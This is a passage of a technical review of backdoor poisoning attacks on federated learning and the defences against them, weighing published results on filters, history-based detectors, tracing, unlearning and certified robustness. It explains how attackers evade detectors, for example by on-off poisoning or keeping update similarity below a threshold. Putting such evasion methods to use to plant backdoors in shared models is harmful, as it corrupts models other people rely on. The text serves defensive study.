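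That does not explain why the long attack was more successful under the trimmed mean and RFA than under plain averaging. These two defences may discount unusual benign updates that would have helped to erase the backdoor. The difference may instead come from the server learning rate, which Dao and colleagues set to 0.1 only for defences that use one, so some of the others may have moved the model further in each round. On CIFAR-10, backdoors under the median, the trimmed mean and RFA reached higher peaks than under plain averaging and then faded sooner, as they would with a higher server learning rate.

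Norm clipping appears to halve the backdoor's lifespan on CIFAR-10, but the average ASR was already just below the 50% threshold when the attack ended, so small fluctuations could change the measured lifespan a great deal. On FEMNIST, clipping made almost no difference to the lifespan.

Krum seems to reverse the usual pattern on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues conclude that it fails against single-shot attacks because the scaled updates are close to one another, so Krum tends to select them. This requires several malicious clients in the same round, as in their version of the attack, because a single scaled update would have no such neighbours. Even with several attackers, Krum held the single-shot backdoor to 0.6% on FEMNIST, so its failure on CIFAR-10 does not show that it is generally weak against these attacks.

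Krum's good results against the long attack also depend on the trigger. On FEMNIST, an edge-case backdoor had an average ASR of 96.5% under Krum, compared with 91.6% under plain averaging. The fixed-pattern attackers also did not try to stay close to the global model, the method Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed for defeating Krum.

The robust learning rate defence adjusts, and can reverse, the server's step for each weight according to the signs of the clients' updates. It blocked most of the fixed-pattern attacks, but it reduced accuracy on FEMNIST from 74.8% to 27.9% even without an attack. A low ASR from a model this inaccurate is weak evidence that the defence is useful. With FoolsGold, which compares clients over time, the single-shot backdoor had an ASR of 100% on both datasets, and the long one had 86.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on FEMNIST.

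Adaptive triggers were much harder to stop. IBA had an ASR of at least 98% under every defence in the table except robust learning rate. Such triggers can fool even a clean model, a weakness that blocking updates alone cannot remove.

Dao and colleagues also measured how accurately filters identify malicious updates in the long attack. Precision is the share of removed updates that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the filter removed. The table covers the fixed pattern.

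| Filter | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Precision, FEMNIST | Recall, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 58.1% | 93.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 29.5% | 42.7% |

In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the updates would be malicious on average, so a filter that removed clients at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME and DeepSight had lower precision, which means they removed benign clients disproportionately often. This could explain why the backdoor was stronger with either filter than under plain averaging, where its ASR was 58.2%.

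FLAME did much better in the EDBA experiments, where it held a fixed pixel pattern to 9.3%. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that FLAME's grouping method is sensitive to its settings and that poor tuning could make it misclassify benign updates. Their result is evidence only that FLAME can fail badly.

The researchers gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know, but its precision still fell to 26.3% on FEMNIST. BackdoorIndicator, which adds an extra task to the model and uses it to check clients' updates, caught many attackers on CIFAR-10 but removed far more benign clients. FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent behaviour across rounds, had a recall of only 20% on CIFAR-10 and left the ASR at 51.9%.

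### Newer attacks on the filters

In recent tests, the attacker knows more about the defence. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks for an attacker who knows the server's method and settings, and sees every benign update before submitting its own. They broke all 13 of the existing defences they tested, including some that combine several methods. They never needed more than four malicious clients out of 20, and they broke some defences with only one.

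The experiment tests whether a defence stays secure once the attacker understands it, and the 13 defences failed. It does not estimate how often real attacks succeed, because no ordinary phone or hospital in a federation would have as much information as the attacker in this experiment. Fenaux and colleagues propose pairing a per-round defence with a method that removes weak backdoors from the model after averaging.

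*Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) tested attacks on federated learning with differential privacy. In one setting, its new attack had a success rate of at least 98% against all six defences tested, and 100% against Krum, FLAME and DeepSight. Main-task accuracy stayed between 84% and 92%. In the same setting, a comparison attack's success rate ranged from 12% to 96% depending on the defence.

In another setting, DeepSight reduced the new attack's success rate from 100% to 18%, and FLAME reduced it to 21%. But accuracy fell from 83% without a defence to 71% with DeepSight and 61% with FLAME. Krum left the attack success rate at 100%. These success rates do not measure how long the backdoor survives.

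### Costs for honest clients and privacy

The median treats a rare backdoor and a rare but legitimate pattern the same way. If only one client in ten uses a regional expression, the model may learn almost nothing about it when updates are combined by median. Averaging keeps a small part of every client's contribution, which is one reason it works well on diverse data.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, without any attack, using the median instead of plain averaging lowered a word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. On FEMNIST, Dao and colleagues found that the median reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 54.1%, while Krum reduced it to 68.2% and norm clipping only to 73.3%.

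Filters can also exclude honest clients in rounds without malicious ones. In such rounds, the false positive rate was 39.3% for FLAME, 25.6% for DeepSight and 99.1% for BackdoorIndicator. Accuracy under BackdoorIndicator was only 61.3%. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to be wrongly excluded.

These defences also conflict with privacy protection, because secure aggregation prevents the server from calculating the updates' median, comparing their directions or inspecting them for backdoors. Zhang and colleagues say this is why deployed systems do not use detection filters. Krum also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who receives the model it selects may be able to reconstruct part of one client's training data.

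Noise is easier than clipping to use with secure aggregation, because the server can add noise to the combined update. The server cannot measure an individual update to clip it, and a malicious client could ignore an instruction to clip its own. Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs, which let a client prove that a hidden number lies within a limit, but noted that efficient versions were still a research problem.

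Lycklama and colleagues built a system around this idea. Each client encrypts its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is within the limit. The server can check the proof but learns only the sum of all the updates. The researchers report that the system scales to the model sizes used in real federated learning, so a server can block scaled single shots without giving up secure aggregation. The server cannot use the proof to recognise a poisoned update that is already within the limit.

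## Defences that compare rounds over time

If the server can read each update and knows which client sent it, repeated poisoning leaves a record for every malicious client, even when no single update looks suspicious.

A simple calculation shows why the record helps. Suppose that each malicious update has two parts, a step of length 1 towards the backdoor, which all malicious clients share, and a random part of length $r$, which varies by client and by round. The server adds up each client's updates over $T$ rounds. The shared steps add up to length $T$, but the random parts only to about $r\sqrt{T}$, because they point in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between two malicious clients' totals is then about

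$$\frac{T^2}{T^2 + r^2T} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2/T}$$

At $r = 2$, the similarity is 0.20 after one round, 0.71 after ten and 0.93 after 50. The similarity between two honest clients with unrelated data would stay near zero. Real honest clients' updates also share some direction because they all train on the same main task, so a high similarity does not prove that two clients are malicious.

### FoolsGold

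*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, a defence based on this kind of similarity. FoolsGold mainly targets sybils, which are multiple accounts that one attacker controls. The server needs only the clients' updates, not test data or an estimate of how many attackers there are.

For each client $i$, the server adds up all updates so far into a total $H_i$ and computes its cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ with every other client's total. It can restrict the comparison to the output-layer weights that matter most to predictions, so that attackers cannot hide by adding noise to irrelevant weights. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity with any other client. An honest client may resemble an attacker by accident, so if $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Each client then receives the weight

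$$a_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

The server divides all the weights by the largest one, replaces each with $\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5$ and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The clipping makes the rule almost all-or-nothing, because any scaled weight below about 0.38 becomes zero and any above about 0.62 becomes one.

Suppose two malicious clients have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with an honest third client. The adjustment lowers the honest client's similarity from 0.2 to 0.04, and that client keeps its full weight. The malicious clients' weight falls from 0.1 to zero. In the calculation above, malicious clients would still have full weight after one round but none after ten.

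Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of one digit. The attackers labelled 1s as 7s. Without a defence, one attacker succeeded on 35.9% of the 1s and two succeeded on 96.2%. FoolsGold stopped even 990 malicious clients. In other tests, which varied how much the clients' data overlapped, the success rate of five attackers stayed below 1% on both digits and faces.

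Most of these results provide little evidence about the value of a long record, because the researchers turned off the history in their main experiments and compared only the current round's updates. In a separate test of the history, with five attackers whose updates were unusually noisy, the attack succeeded without the history and failed with it, as the calculation would predict. Every client took part in every round, so the server had far more data on each one than random selection would provide.

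FoolsGold performs worst against a single attacker, because no other attacker sends similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, and the combination stopped simultaneous attacks by a lone attacker and a group of five.

An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works can also poison less often. In one test, two malicious clients tracked how similar their updates were to each other. They sent poisoned updates only while the similarity was below a chosen threshold, and sent noise the rest of the time. FoolsGold caught them if the threshold was above 0.27. With a threshold of 0.01, they could escape detection, but they poisoned so rarely that an attacker would need at least ten malicious clients for each honest client whose data contradicted the attack, compared with slightly more than one under plain averaging.

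### FoolsGold and the distributed backdoor

Xie and colleagues tested FoolsGold against their continuous attack. On MNIST, 20 rounds after the attack began, the distributed backdoor had an attack success rate of 91.55%, compared with 2.91% for the undivided trigger.

| Dataset | Number of distributed attackers | Their combined weight | Weight of the single undivided attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan records | 3 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
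| MNIST | 4 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold removed more than half of the distributed attackers' influence, but their combined weight was still over twice that of the single attacker. Xie and colleagues attribute the distributed attack's success to this larger combined weight.

The MNIST result is weaker evidence that splitting the trigger defeats FoolsGold. The undivided attacker kept its full weight, so FoolsGold did not cause its low success rate. That attacker was one client competing with nine honest ones, while the distributed attack had four clients that kept almost all of their weight. The test also leaves out the case FoolsGold is meant to handle, in which several attackers use the same trigger.

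### FLDetector

FLDetector compares each client with its own past instead of with other clients. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from the idea that an honest client's next update should be roughly predictable. (This is a different team from the one behind Neurotoxin.) The client's data stays the same, so its update changes mainly because the global model has moved. The server predicts

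$$\hat{u}_i^t = u_i^{t-1} + \hat{B}^t\left(G^t - G^{t-1}\right)$$

where $u_i^{t-1}$ is the client's previous update and $\hat{B}^t$ estimates how updates change as the model moves. The server calculates this term with L-BFGS, a standard method for inferring curvature from recent changes in the model and the updates.

A client's score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, relative to the other clients' distances and averaged over recent rounds. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups and flags the group with the higher average score.

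Zhang, Cao and colleagues report accurate detection on three benchmark datasets, but the results were much less favourable in a later test by Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), described in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. In that test, 20% of the clients were malicious and poisoned every round. All clients took part in every round, so the server had complete records. The table covers unscaled backdoor poisoning and ALIE ("a little is enough"), an attack whose updates are calculated to evade detection.

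| Dataset | Honest clients flagged, unscaled | Malicious clients missed, unscaled | Honest clients flagged, ALIE | Malicious clients missed, ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8% | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.8% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 43.8% | 87.5% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Sentiment140 | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |

Under the ALIE attack, FLDetector misclassified every client on three of the datasets. This may be because the attackers' calculated updates were steadier than those of honest clients, who train on random batches. A rule that flags the less predictable group would then flag the honest clients. Neil Gong co-wrote both papers, so FLDetector is less likely to have been set up carelessly.

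FLDetector appears unreliable at detecting clients that poison their data but otherwise train normally, especially on harder tasks, as Dao and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues argue that it fundamentally cannot detect such clients, because these clients' updates are consistent from round to round. Their own results suggest that this claim is too strong, since FLDetector still classified 96% of clients correctly on MNIST under the unscaled attack, which is of this kind.

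*Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta et al., 2022) keeps both a long and a short record of each client's updates, and claims to detect malicious clients even when they make up 47.5% of the total. A short record should change faster when a client turns malicious after a long honest period, while a long one averages out more noise. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that existing detectors, including FLDetector, often flag honest clients, particularly when some attackers plant backdoors while others try to ruin the model. It proposes SafeFL, in which the server generates its own dataset to help identify malicious clients.

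### On-off attacks

An attacker can weaken the record by behaving honestly in some rounds. In the earlier calculation, if a client poisons only a fraction $q$ of its rounds, the similarity between two malicious clients becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2/(q^2T)}$$

At $q = 1/4$ and $r = 2$, the similarity after ten rounds is 0.14 instead of 0.71, and it takes 160 rounds to reach 0.71. The attacker can submit 40 poisoned updates before the similarity reaches that level, compared with ten if it poisons every round. But the backdoor has time to fade between poisoned rounds, so the attacker accepts a somewhat weaker backdoor in exchange for being harder to detect.

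In *Never Too Late*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied an on-off multi-shot attack, in which honest rounds separate the poisoned ones. On MNIST, the server selected ten of 100 clients per round. Three malicious clients poisoned five rounds, with three honest rounds between attacks. The attack success rate reached 92% over the first four attacks and levelled off at about 94%, while accuracy on clean images remained stable.

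The attack did not trigger FedCav, a defence in which clients report the global model's error on their own data. FedCav flags a round if at least half of the clients report much higher errors than before. A backdoored model still works on clean images, so honest clients reported no unusual errors. HFLens, which plots models as points on a plane to make outliers visible, did not separate the attacked rounds from the others either.

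The malicious models also resembled the global model almost as closely as the honest ones did. With unevenly distributed data, the average cosine similarity was 0.727 for malicious clients and 0.746 for honest ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only limited evidence that the two groups are indistinguishable, because five attacks by three clients produce only 15 malicious models. After the first attack, honest clients also start training from a poisoned model, which makes their models harder to tell apart from the attackers'.

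Zeng and colleagues did not test FoolsGold or FLDetector, so their experiment does not show that on-off attacks defeat defences that keep a record of each client. The schedule also requires unusual luck or some control over client selection. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random, three particular clients are all chosen in only about one round in 1,350.

### Tracing attackers after someone finds the backdoor

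The defences so far try to catch malicious clients during training, before anyone knows what the backdoor does. Tracing has the drawback that it starts only after the attack has succeeded, when someone has found a triggered input that the model misclassifies. The server can then use that input to work out what behaviour to look for in its stored records.

Zeng and colleagues first use the example to find the attacked rounds. The server runs the example through the stored global model from every round and measures how similar each output is to that of the final, backdoored model. High similarity shows only that the backdoor was already present, so the method looks for sudden changes in similarity from one round to the next. It uses three similarity measures and three outlier detectors that decide by majority vote.

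Next, the server counts how many suspicious rounds each client took part in and flags clients that appear in more than two. Zeng and colleagues assume that an attacker takes part in at least half of the attacked rounds and an honest client in at most a tenth. They reason that two appearances are therefore at least 25 times as likely for an attacker as for an honest client. But if three of 100 clients are attackers, a client with two appearances has only about a 44% chance of being malicious. A third appearance raises this to about 79%, which supports requiring more than two.

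With five attacked rounds on MNIST and an undivided trigger, 84.5% of the rounds the method flagged were real attacks, and it found 60.7% of all attacks. With 12 attacked rounds, it found only 48.3%, because the later attacks added little to an established backdoor. The next table shows how well it identified the attackers on MNIST after five attacked rounds.

| Malicious clients | Precision, whole trigger | Recall, whole trigger | Precision, split trigger | Recall, split trigger |
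|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.2% | 83.3% | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 69.3% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 56.0% |
| 7 | 63.6% | 52.2% | 69.3% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 52.7% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 41.6% |

Even in the easiest case, almost a third of the accused clients were honest. That may be acceptable if the server only wants to remove suspicious updates and repair the model, but the accusations are a poor basis for punishing clients.

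Jia and colleagues trace clients more directly, with a method called FLForensics. The server stores the global model and all updates from every tenth round. Given a misclassified input $x$ and the attacker's label $\tau$, it calculates an influence score for each client:

$$I_i = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(x,\tau;G^t)^\top u_i^t$$

The sum covers the stored rounds in which the client took part. Here $\eta_t$ is the server learning rate, and $\ell$ is the model's error when $\tau$ counts as the correct answer. A high score means the client's updates pushed the model towards the attacker's output.

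Honest clients with many images of the target class can also score highly, so the server calculates a second score with a random input in place of $x$. Those honest clients tend to score highly on both, while malicious clients score highly only on the first. The server groups clients by their two scores and flags groups that fit the malicious pattern.

Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics missed at most 12.5% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest ones. The default attack, in which 20% of clients poisoned every round, was again the easiest to trace. The researchers then varied the attack schedule on CIFAR-10.

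| Poisoning schedule | ASR | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Every fifth round | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every tenth round | 11.6% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Each round with probability 0.5 | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Each round with probability 0.2 | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the schedules that hide attackers also weaken the backdoor. The random schedules support this conclusion better than the regular ones, because the server also stored updates at regular intervals. A regular attack could therefore coincide with every stored round or with none. The method found all the malicious clients under the regular schedules, which suggests that the attacks did coincide with stored rounds. An attacker who knew the storage schedule could avoid those rounds.

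The table also shows that timing affects the attack itself. Poisoning every fifth round and poisoning each round with probability 0.2 produce the same average number of malicious updates, but the ASR was 73% with the regular schedule and 20% with the random one. Under the regular schedule, all 20 malicious clients poison together and make up a fifth of that round's updates. If they choose independently, only about four poison in any round, and the 96 other updates may outweigh theirs. The regular schedule may also have a higher ASR because training ended soon after a poisoned round.

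### When the server has no useful record

These methods have very little data on a client that poisons once and never returns. FoolsGold, which failed to stop the single-shot backdoor of Dao and colleagues, has only one update per client to compare, and FLDetector has no earlier update on which to base a prediction. The tracing rule of Zeng and colleagues needs a client to appear three times. FLForensics could in principle identify a single poisoned update, but when it stores only every tenth round, there is a 10% chance that it kept that update. It also rescales every update to the same length, which removes the most conspicuous feature of an update scaled by 100, its size.

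Rare selection causes similar problems for longer attacks. FLDetector's prediction uses the client's update from the previous round, but if the server selects a client 10% of the time, that client takes part in both of two given consecutive rounds only 1% of the time. The server could use an older update, but the prediction would be less accurate. FLForensics still identified every malicious client when the server selected 10% of clients per round, but it stored all 1,500 rounds in that test, which gave it about 150 updates per client. It would have almost no updates from a phone that the server selects once in 10,000 rounds.

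An attacker can create the same problem by changing accounts, because each new identity starts with an empty history. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers can get past any account checks. But if the attacker uses each client only once, five attacked rounds with three malicious clients each would require 15 clients instead of three. Zeng and colleagues also found that the backdoor then formed more slowly and honest training weakened it more easily, perhaps because different clients' poisoned updates partly conflict.

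Secure aggregation rules out all of these methods, and Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that the system does not use it. Tracing exposes clients even more than ordinary filtering does, because the server has to keep their updates long after training. FLForensics stored about 15 GB for 100 clients on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who broke into the server after training could read these updates.

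Tracing also requires the backdoor to last until someone notices it, because both methods start from a triggered input that the released model misclassifies.

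## Removing a backdoor from the global model

Identifying an attacker does not remove a backdoor that is already in the global model. To remove it, the server can wait for benign training to erase it, retrain the model, or change the weights that seem to store it. These methods work best if the attacker has left, because an attacker who still takes part can plant the backdoor again.

The toy model gives a rough estimate of how long a repair lasts against an attacker who poisons every round. With the same settings as before, the backdoor works again after 35 rounds if the repair removed it completely, but after only 21 if the repair left it at a quarter of its maximum strength.

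### Further training and retraining

Further benign training is the simplest remedy, since many federations keep training anyway. If the attacker has left, the backdoor usually fades, though sometimes only after hundreds of rounds. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) call this natural forgetting in *FedUP* and consider it inefficient once a model has converged. If poisoning continues, extra rounds give the attacker more chances to strengthen the backdoor.

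It is unclear how differences between clients' data affect how long a backdoor takes to fade. Romandini and colleagues found that natural forgetting worked better when clients had dissimilar data, and they argue that more varied updates overwrite more of the attacker's changes. But in Sun, Li and colleagues' ten-image tests, the attack's effect lasted longer when data were unevenly distributed. That attack used no trigger, which may explain some of the disagreement.

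Retraining from scratch avoids waiting for the model to forget the backdoor, but clients have no safe model until retraining finishes. It also works only if the server can exclude the attackers, because any malicious client it misses can poison the new run. Zeng and colleagues point out that a retrained model is not guaranteed to be free of backdoors.

Retraining only on clients the server trusts would solve this problem, but the model would learn nothing from other clients' data. Fine-tuning the existing model on trusted data takes less computation. Zeng and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning can neutralise a carefully made backdoor if the server doesn't know what the poisoned data looked like.

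Romandini and colleagues describe two methods that can shorten retraining by using stored updates. FedEraser replays the training history with only the remaining clients and recalibrates their old updates, but this can take as many rounds as the original training. FedRecover estimates the updates that clients would have sent in a clean run, using the same curvature method as FLDetector. Both require the server to keep clients' updates throughout training, as tracing does.

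### Pruning unused neurons

Some neurons in a network respond weakly to ordinary inputs, and a backdoor may rely on them. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) remove these neurons without access to the clients' data. Each client ranks the neurons in one layer by how strongly its data activates them. The server averages the rankings and removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a small validation set starts to drop. In another version, clients only vote to keep or remove each neuron, which limits how much a malicious client can distort the result.

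All clients took part in every round, so the server received scaled, poisoned updates throughout training. On MNIST, the researchers tested 18 combinations of original and target digit. Pruning brought the ASR below 10% in five cases when it was based on rankings and in seven when it was based on votes. In the rest, the ASR stayed above 97%. The researchers explain that backdoors sometimes use the same neurons as normal recognition, so the server has to stop pruning before it removes them.

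They therefore added a step that sets unusually large positive or negative weights to zero. Together, the two steps reduced the average ASR from 99.7% to 8.4%, but accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.4%. Zeroing extreme weights was enough by itself on a very small network but had no effect on a larger one, perhaps because the backdoor there was spread over many redundant neurons and did not depend on extreme weights.

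To recover accuracy, clients fine-tuned the pruned model for about ten rounds. The attackers also took part, and the ASR rose again. Zeroing the extreme weights after fine-tuning brought the average ASR down to 4.7%, with accuracy at 96.9%. The timing of this step therefore matters while an attacker is active, and the server would have to repeat it if training continued. If the attacker had already left, fine-tuning should weaken the backdoor further, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

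### Unlearning known malicious updates

A server that has identified the attackers can try to remove their contributions from the model, a process called unlearning. Zeng and colleagues trace the attackers in their on-off attack, then subtract the suspicious updates. They report that this removed the backdoor's influence in all their tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a performance drop of less than 6%. Some of this loss may come from subtracting the updates of honest clients that the tracing method wrongly flags.

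Subtraction becomes less accurate as training continues. Suppose a single poisoned update moved the model a distance of 1 towards a backdoor, and benign training has since removed 60% of that shift. Subtracting the whole update would move the model 0.6 too far in the other direction. Later benign clients also trained on the poisoned model, so their updates differ from those of a clean run. The method should therefore be most accurate soon after a single-shot attack. After a long attack, the oldest poisoned updates are the least reliable guide to what remains in the model.

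FedUP avoids the need for a long record. It uses only the models from the latest round and works as follows:

1. The server averages the malicious clients' models and the benign clients' models separately.
2. It gives each weight $j$ a score based on how much the two averages disagree and how large the weight is in the global model.
3. It sets the highest-scoring weights in each convolutional and fully connected layer of the benign average to zero.
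4. The remaining clients train the pruned model for a few rounds to restore its accuracy.

If $w_j^{\text{mal}}$ and $w_j^{\text{ben}}$ are the two averages, the score is

$$\left(w_j^{\text{mal}} - w_j^{\text{ben}}\right)^2 \left|G_j\right|$$

The absolute value follows the paper's description of the method. The algorithm printed in the paper multiplies by the signed weight instead, which would give every negative weight a score of zero or less and so keep most of them from being pruned.

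In FedUP, the server prunes more weights when clients have similar data, because malicious updates are then easier to separate from benign ones. Romandini and colleagues report pruning about 10% of the weights for similar data and 5% for dissimilar data, although their formula gives nearly 14% for similar data. They tested FedUP against backdoors and mislabelled data, with up to just under half of the clients malicious. They report that it reduced the attack's success to the level of a model retrained from scratch, while preserving performance on benign data.

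The method is suited to cases where the attackers are still poisoning when the server detects them, because the server can then see from their latest models which weights they are trying to change. If they poisoned once and have since behaved honestly or left, the latest round contains little or no evidence of where the backdoor is. If the server detects a single-shot attack in the round it arrives, the server can simply exclude the poisoned update.

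FedUP also cannot stop attackers the server has missed, since they take part in the recovery rounds. The server can unlearn again when it finds them, but FedUP requires a minimum gap between repairs, for example ten rounds, so that attackers cannot disrupt training by triggering one repair after another.

Attackers can also use unlearning. Some systems let clients ask the server to remove the influence of their data. In *BadFU* (2025), an attacker plants a dormant backdoor during training and later activates it with a legitimate unlearning request. Measuring lifespan from the last poisoned update would miss this threat, because the backdoor starts working only after the request.

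### Resetting part of a LoRA model

Vuillod and colleagues tested a simple remedy for the long backdoor lifespans they had found with LoRA. Every five rounds, the server reset 1% of the rank-2 vision transformer's trained parameters to their starting values.

After a 200-round attack, the backdoor faded within a few hundred rounds with resets, compared with more than 1,500 without them. Accuracy differed by less than 0.5%. The researchers report the same effect for Neurotoxin, A3FL and the distributed attack.

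Each reset returns about 814 of the 81,400 trained weights to their starting values. If the server chose them at random, half of all the weights would be reset at least once within about 345 rounds. If it went through the weights in order, it would reset all of them in 500 rounds. Both timescales fit the observed fading.

The toy model suggests why such a small intervention can have a large effect. If resetting 1% of the weights removes 1% of the backdoor's strength, the backdoor loses about 0.2% of its strength per round.

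| Benign overwriting per round | Survival without resets | Survival with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1,733 rounds | 289 rounds |
| 2% | 34 rounds | 31 rounds |

Both rows start from a strength of 2. Resets barely affect a backdoor that benign training already erases quickly, but they greatly shorten the life of one that would otherwise persist.

Vuillod and colleagues designed the resets to shorten a backdoor's lifespan, not to prevent an attacker from planting it. While poisoning continues, the attackers also help retrain the reset weights. In the toy model with 2% overwriting per round, resets would lower the backdoor's maximum strength only from 2 to 1.82, well above the threshold of 1 it needs to work. A server could also limit new poisoned updates by combining the resets with norm clipping, as the researchers did.

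### Disrupting the lasting effect with FL-WBC

FL-WBC (White Blood Cell for Federated Learning) runs on the benign clients' devices. Sun, Li and colleagues based it on their finding that an attack's effect persists in directions where the benign loss is flat. Benign clients add noise to the weights in those directions during training so that the effect does not carry over unchanged between rounds.

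Calculating the full Hessian would be too expensive, so each client uses a shortcut. Let $d_j$ be the change in weight $j$ during the current training step and $d_j'$ the change during the previous one. The client draws a random number $\xi_j$, and if

$$\frac{|d_j - d_j'|}{\alpha} \le |\xi_j|$$

it adds $\alpha\xi_j$ to the weight, where $\alpha$ is the local learning rate. A small difference between the two steps means that the gradient has hardly changed, which suggests that the loss is flat there. This is only a rough test, because the gradient may also have stayed the same simply because the weights barely moved.

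In the experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which half of the ten clients were malicious. When the attackers targeted one image, FL-WBC reduced the model's confidence in the wrong label to below 50% within one round if clients had similar data, and within five rounds if they did not. Accuracy fell by less than 5%. For the same loss of accuracy, noise based on differential privacy took more than five rounds if clients had similar data and more than ten if they did not.

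With ten target images, FL-WBC removed the effect in one round and reduced accuracy by less than 3% for similar data and 10% for dissimilar data. The differential-privacy methods reduced accuracy by more than 9% and 40%, respectively, to achieve the same result. The paper's abstract describes the accuracy loss as almost zero, which seems too favourable for the dissimilar case.

These tests cover repeated attacks with clean rounds between them. If an attack occurs in 10% of rounds and its effect lasts for one round, about 10% of the global models are compromised. If the effect lasts for five rounds, the share rises to about 41%. The researchers did not test an attacker who poisons every round, which would leave no clean rounds for the model to recover in.

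Server-side defences can reduce the damage from each attack. The coordinate-wise median alone failed in these tests, but adding FL-WBC removed the attack's effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five when their data differed. Using both defences reduced accuracy by less than 7%.

Sun, Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot adapt to FL-WBC because the noise is random. However, an attacker does not have to predict the noise to keep sending poisoned updates. The researchers also did not test the defence against backdoors with triggers.

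### What CRFL guarantees

Most defences offer only experimental evidence that they work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, instead prove that a limited amount of poisoning cannot change certain predictions. (This team overlaps with the one behind the distributed backdoor.)

In each round of CRFL, the server averages the updates, shrinks the global model's weights if their norm exceeds a limit, then adds Gaussian noise to every weight. Ordinary norm clipping instead limits the size of each client's update. Because CRFL changes only the combined model, the server does not need to inspect individual updates.

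When training ends, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in the experiments), which vote on each input. If the winning label leads by enough, the server can calculate a certified radius. If the attacker changed its training examples by less than this radius, the prediction is guaranteed to match that of a model trained without the attack.

The proof assumes that every malicious client attacks once, that all of them attack in the same round, and that they train honestly in every other round. They may scale their updates. The guarantee therefore covers a coordinated single-shot attack. If $T$ is the attack round and $E$ the final round, the radius has the form

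$$\mathrm{RAD} = C\prod_{t=T+1}^{E}\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{M_t}{\sigma_t}\right)-1\right)^{-1/2}$$

Here $M_t$ is the limit on the model's length, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. $C$ is smaller when there are more attackers, or when they scale their updates more or poison more of their data. The server has to assume values for these three quantities because it cannot observe them directly.

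Each clean round after the attack multiplies the radius by a number greater than 1, which strengthens the guarantee. The increase depends on the ratio $M_t/\sigma_t$. Fifty clean rounds would make the radius 3.2 times as large at a ratio of 2, but only 7% larger at a ratio of 3.

The ratios in the experiments were above 200, so clean rounds had practically no effect on the radius. Xie, Chen and colleagues found that more training did not increase the largest certified radius, which they attribute to numerical problems. But at such ratios, the increase would be negligible even with exact arithmetic. They also raised the limit $M_t$ during training, which makes the radius approach a finite value as the number of clean rounds grows.

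Lowering the ratio is hardly practical, because the added noise would make the model useless. The MNIST model had about 7,850 weights, so at a ratio of 2 the norm of the noise would typically be 44 times the largest model norm the server allows. Clean training still helped in practice, since the distance between the poisoned model and a cleanly trained one shrank after the attack.

The proof does not cover repeated poisoning. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest applying the analysis to each attack in a fixed-frequency schedule, but they neither prove nor test this extension. A continuous attack would leave no clean rounds between poisoned ones, and the effects of successive attacks could add up.

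The guarantee also assumes a convex loss, which rules out ordinary deep networks, and the experiments used a simple linear classifier. The researchers calculated the radius with a formula for poisoned examples that keep their original labels, but their attackers changed the labels.

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL against a stronger attack called F3BA. CRFL could stop the attack only by adding so much noise that the model lost a great deal of accuracy.

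### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training as soon as the model is accurate enough, before a slow attack has time to plant its backdoor. Vuillod and colleagues recommend it for systems that need only a short training period. The table shows how many rounds their vision transformer needed to reach 95% accuracy and a 95% ASR when attackers poisoned from the start.

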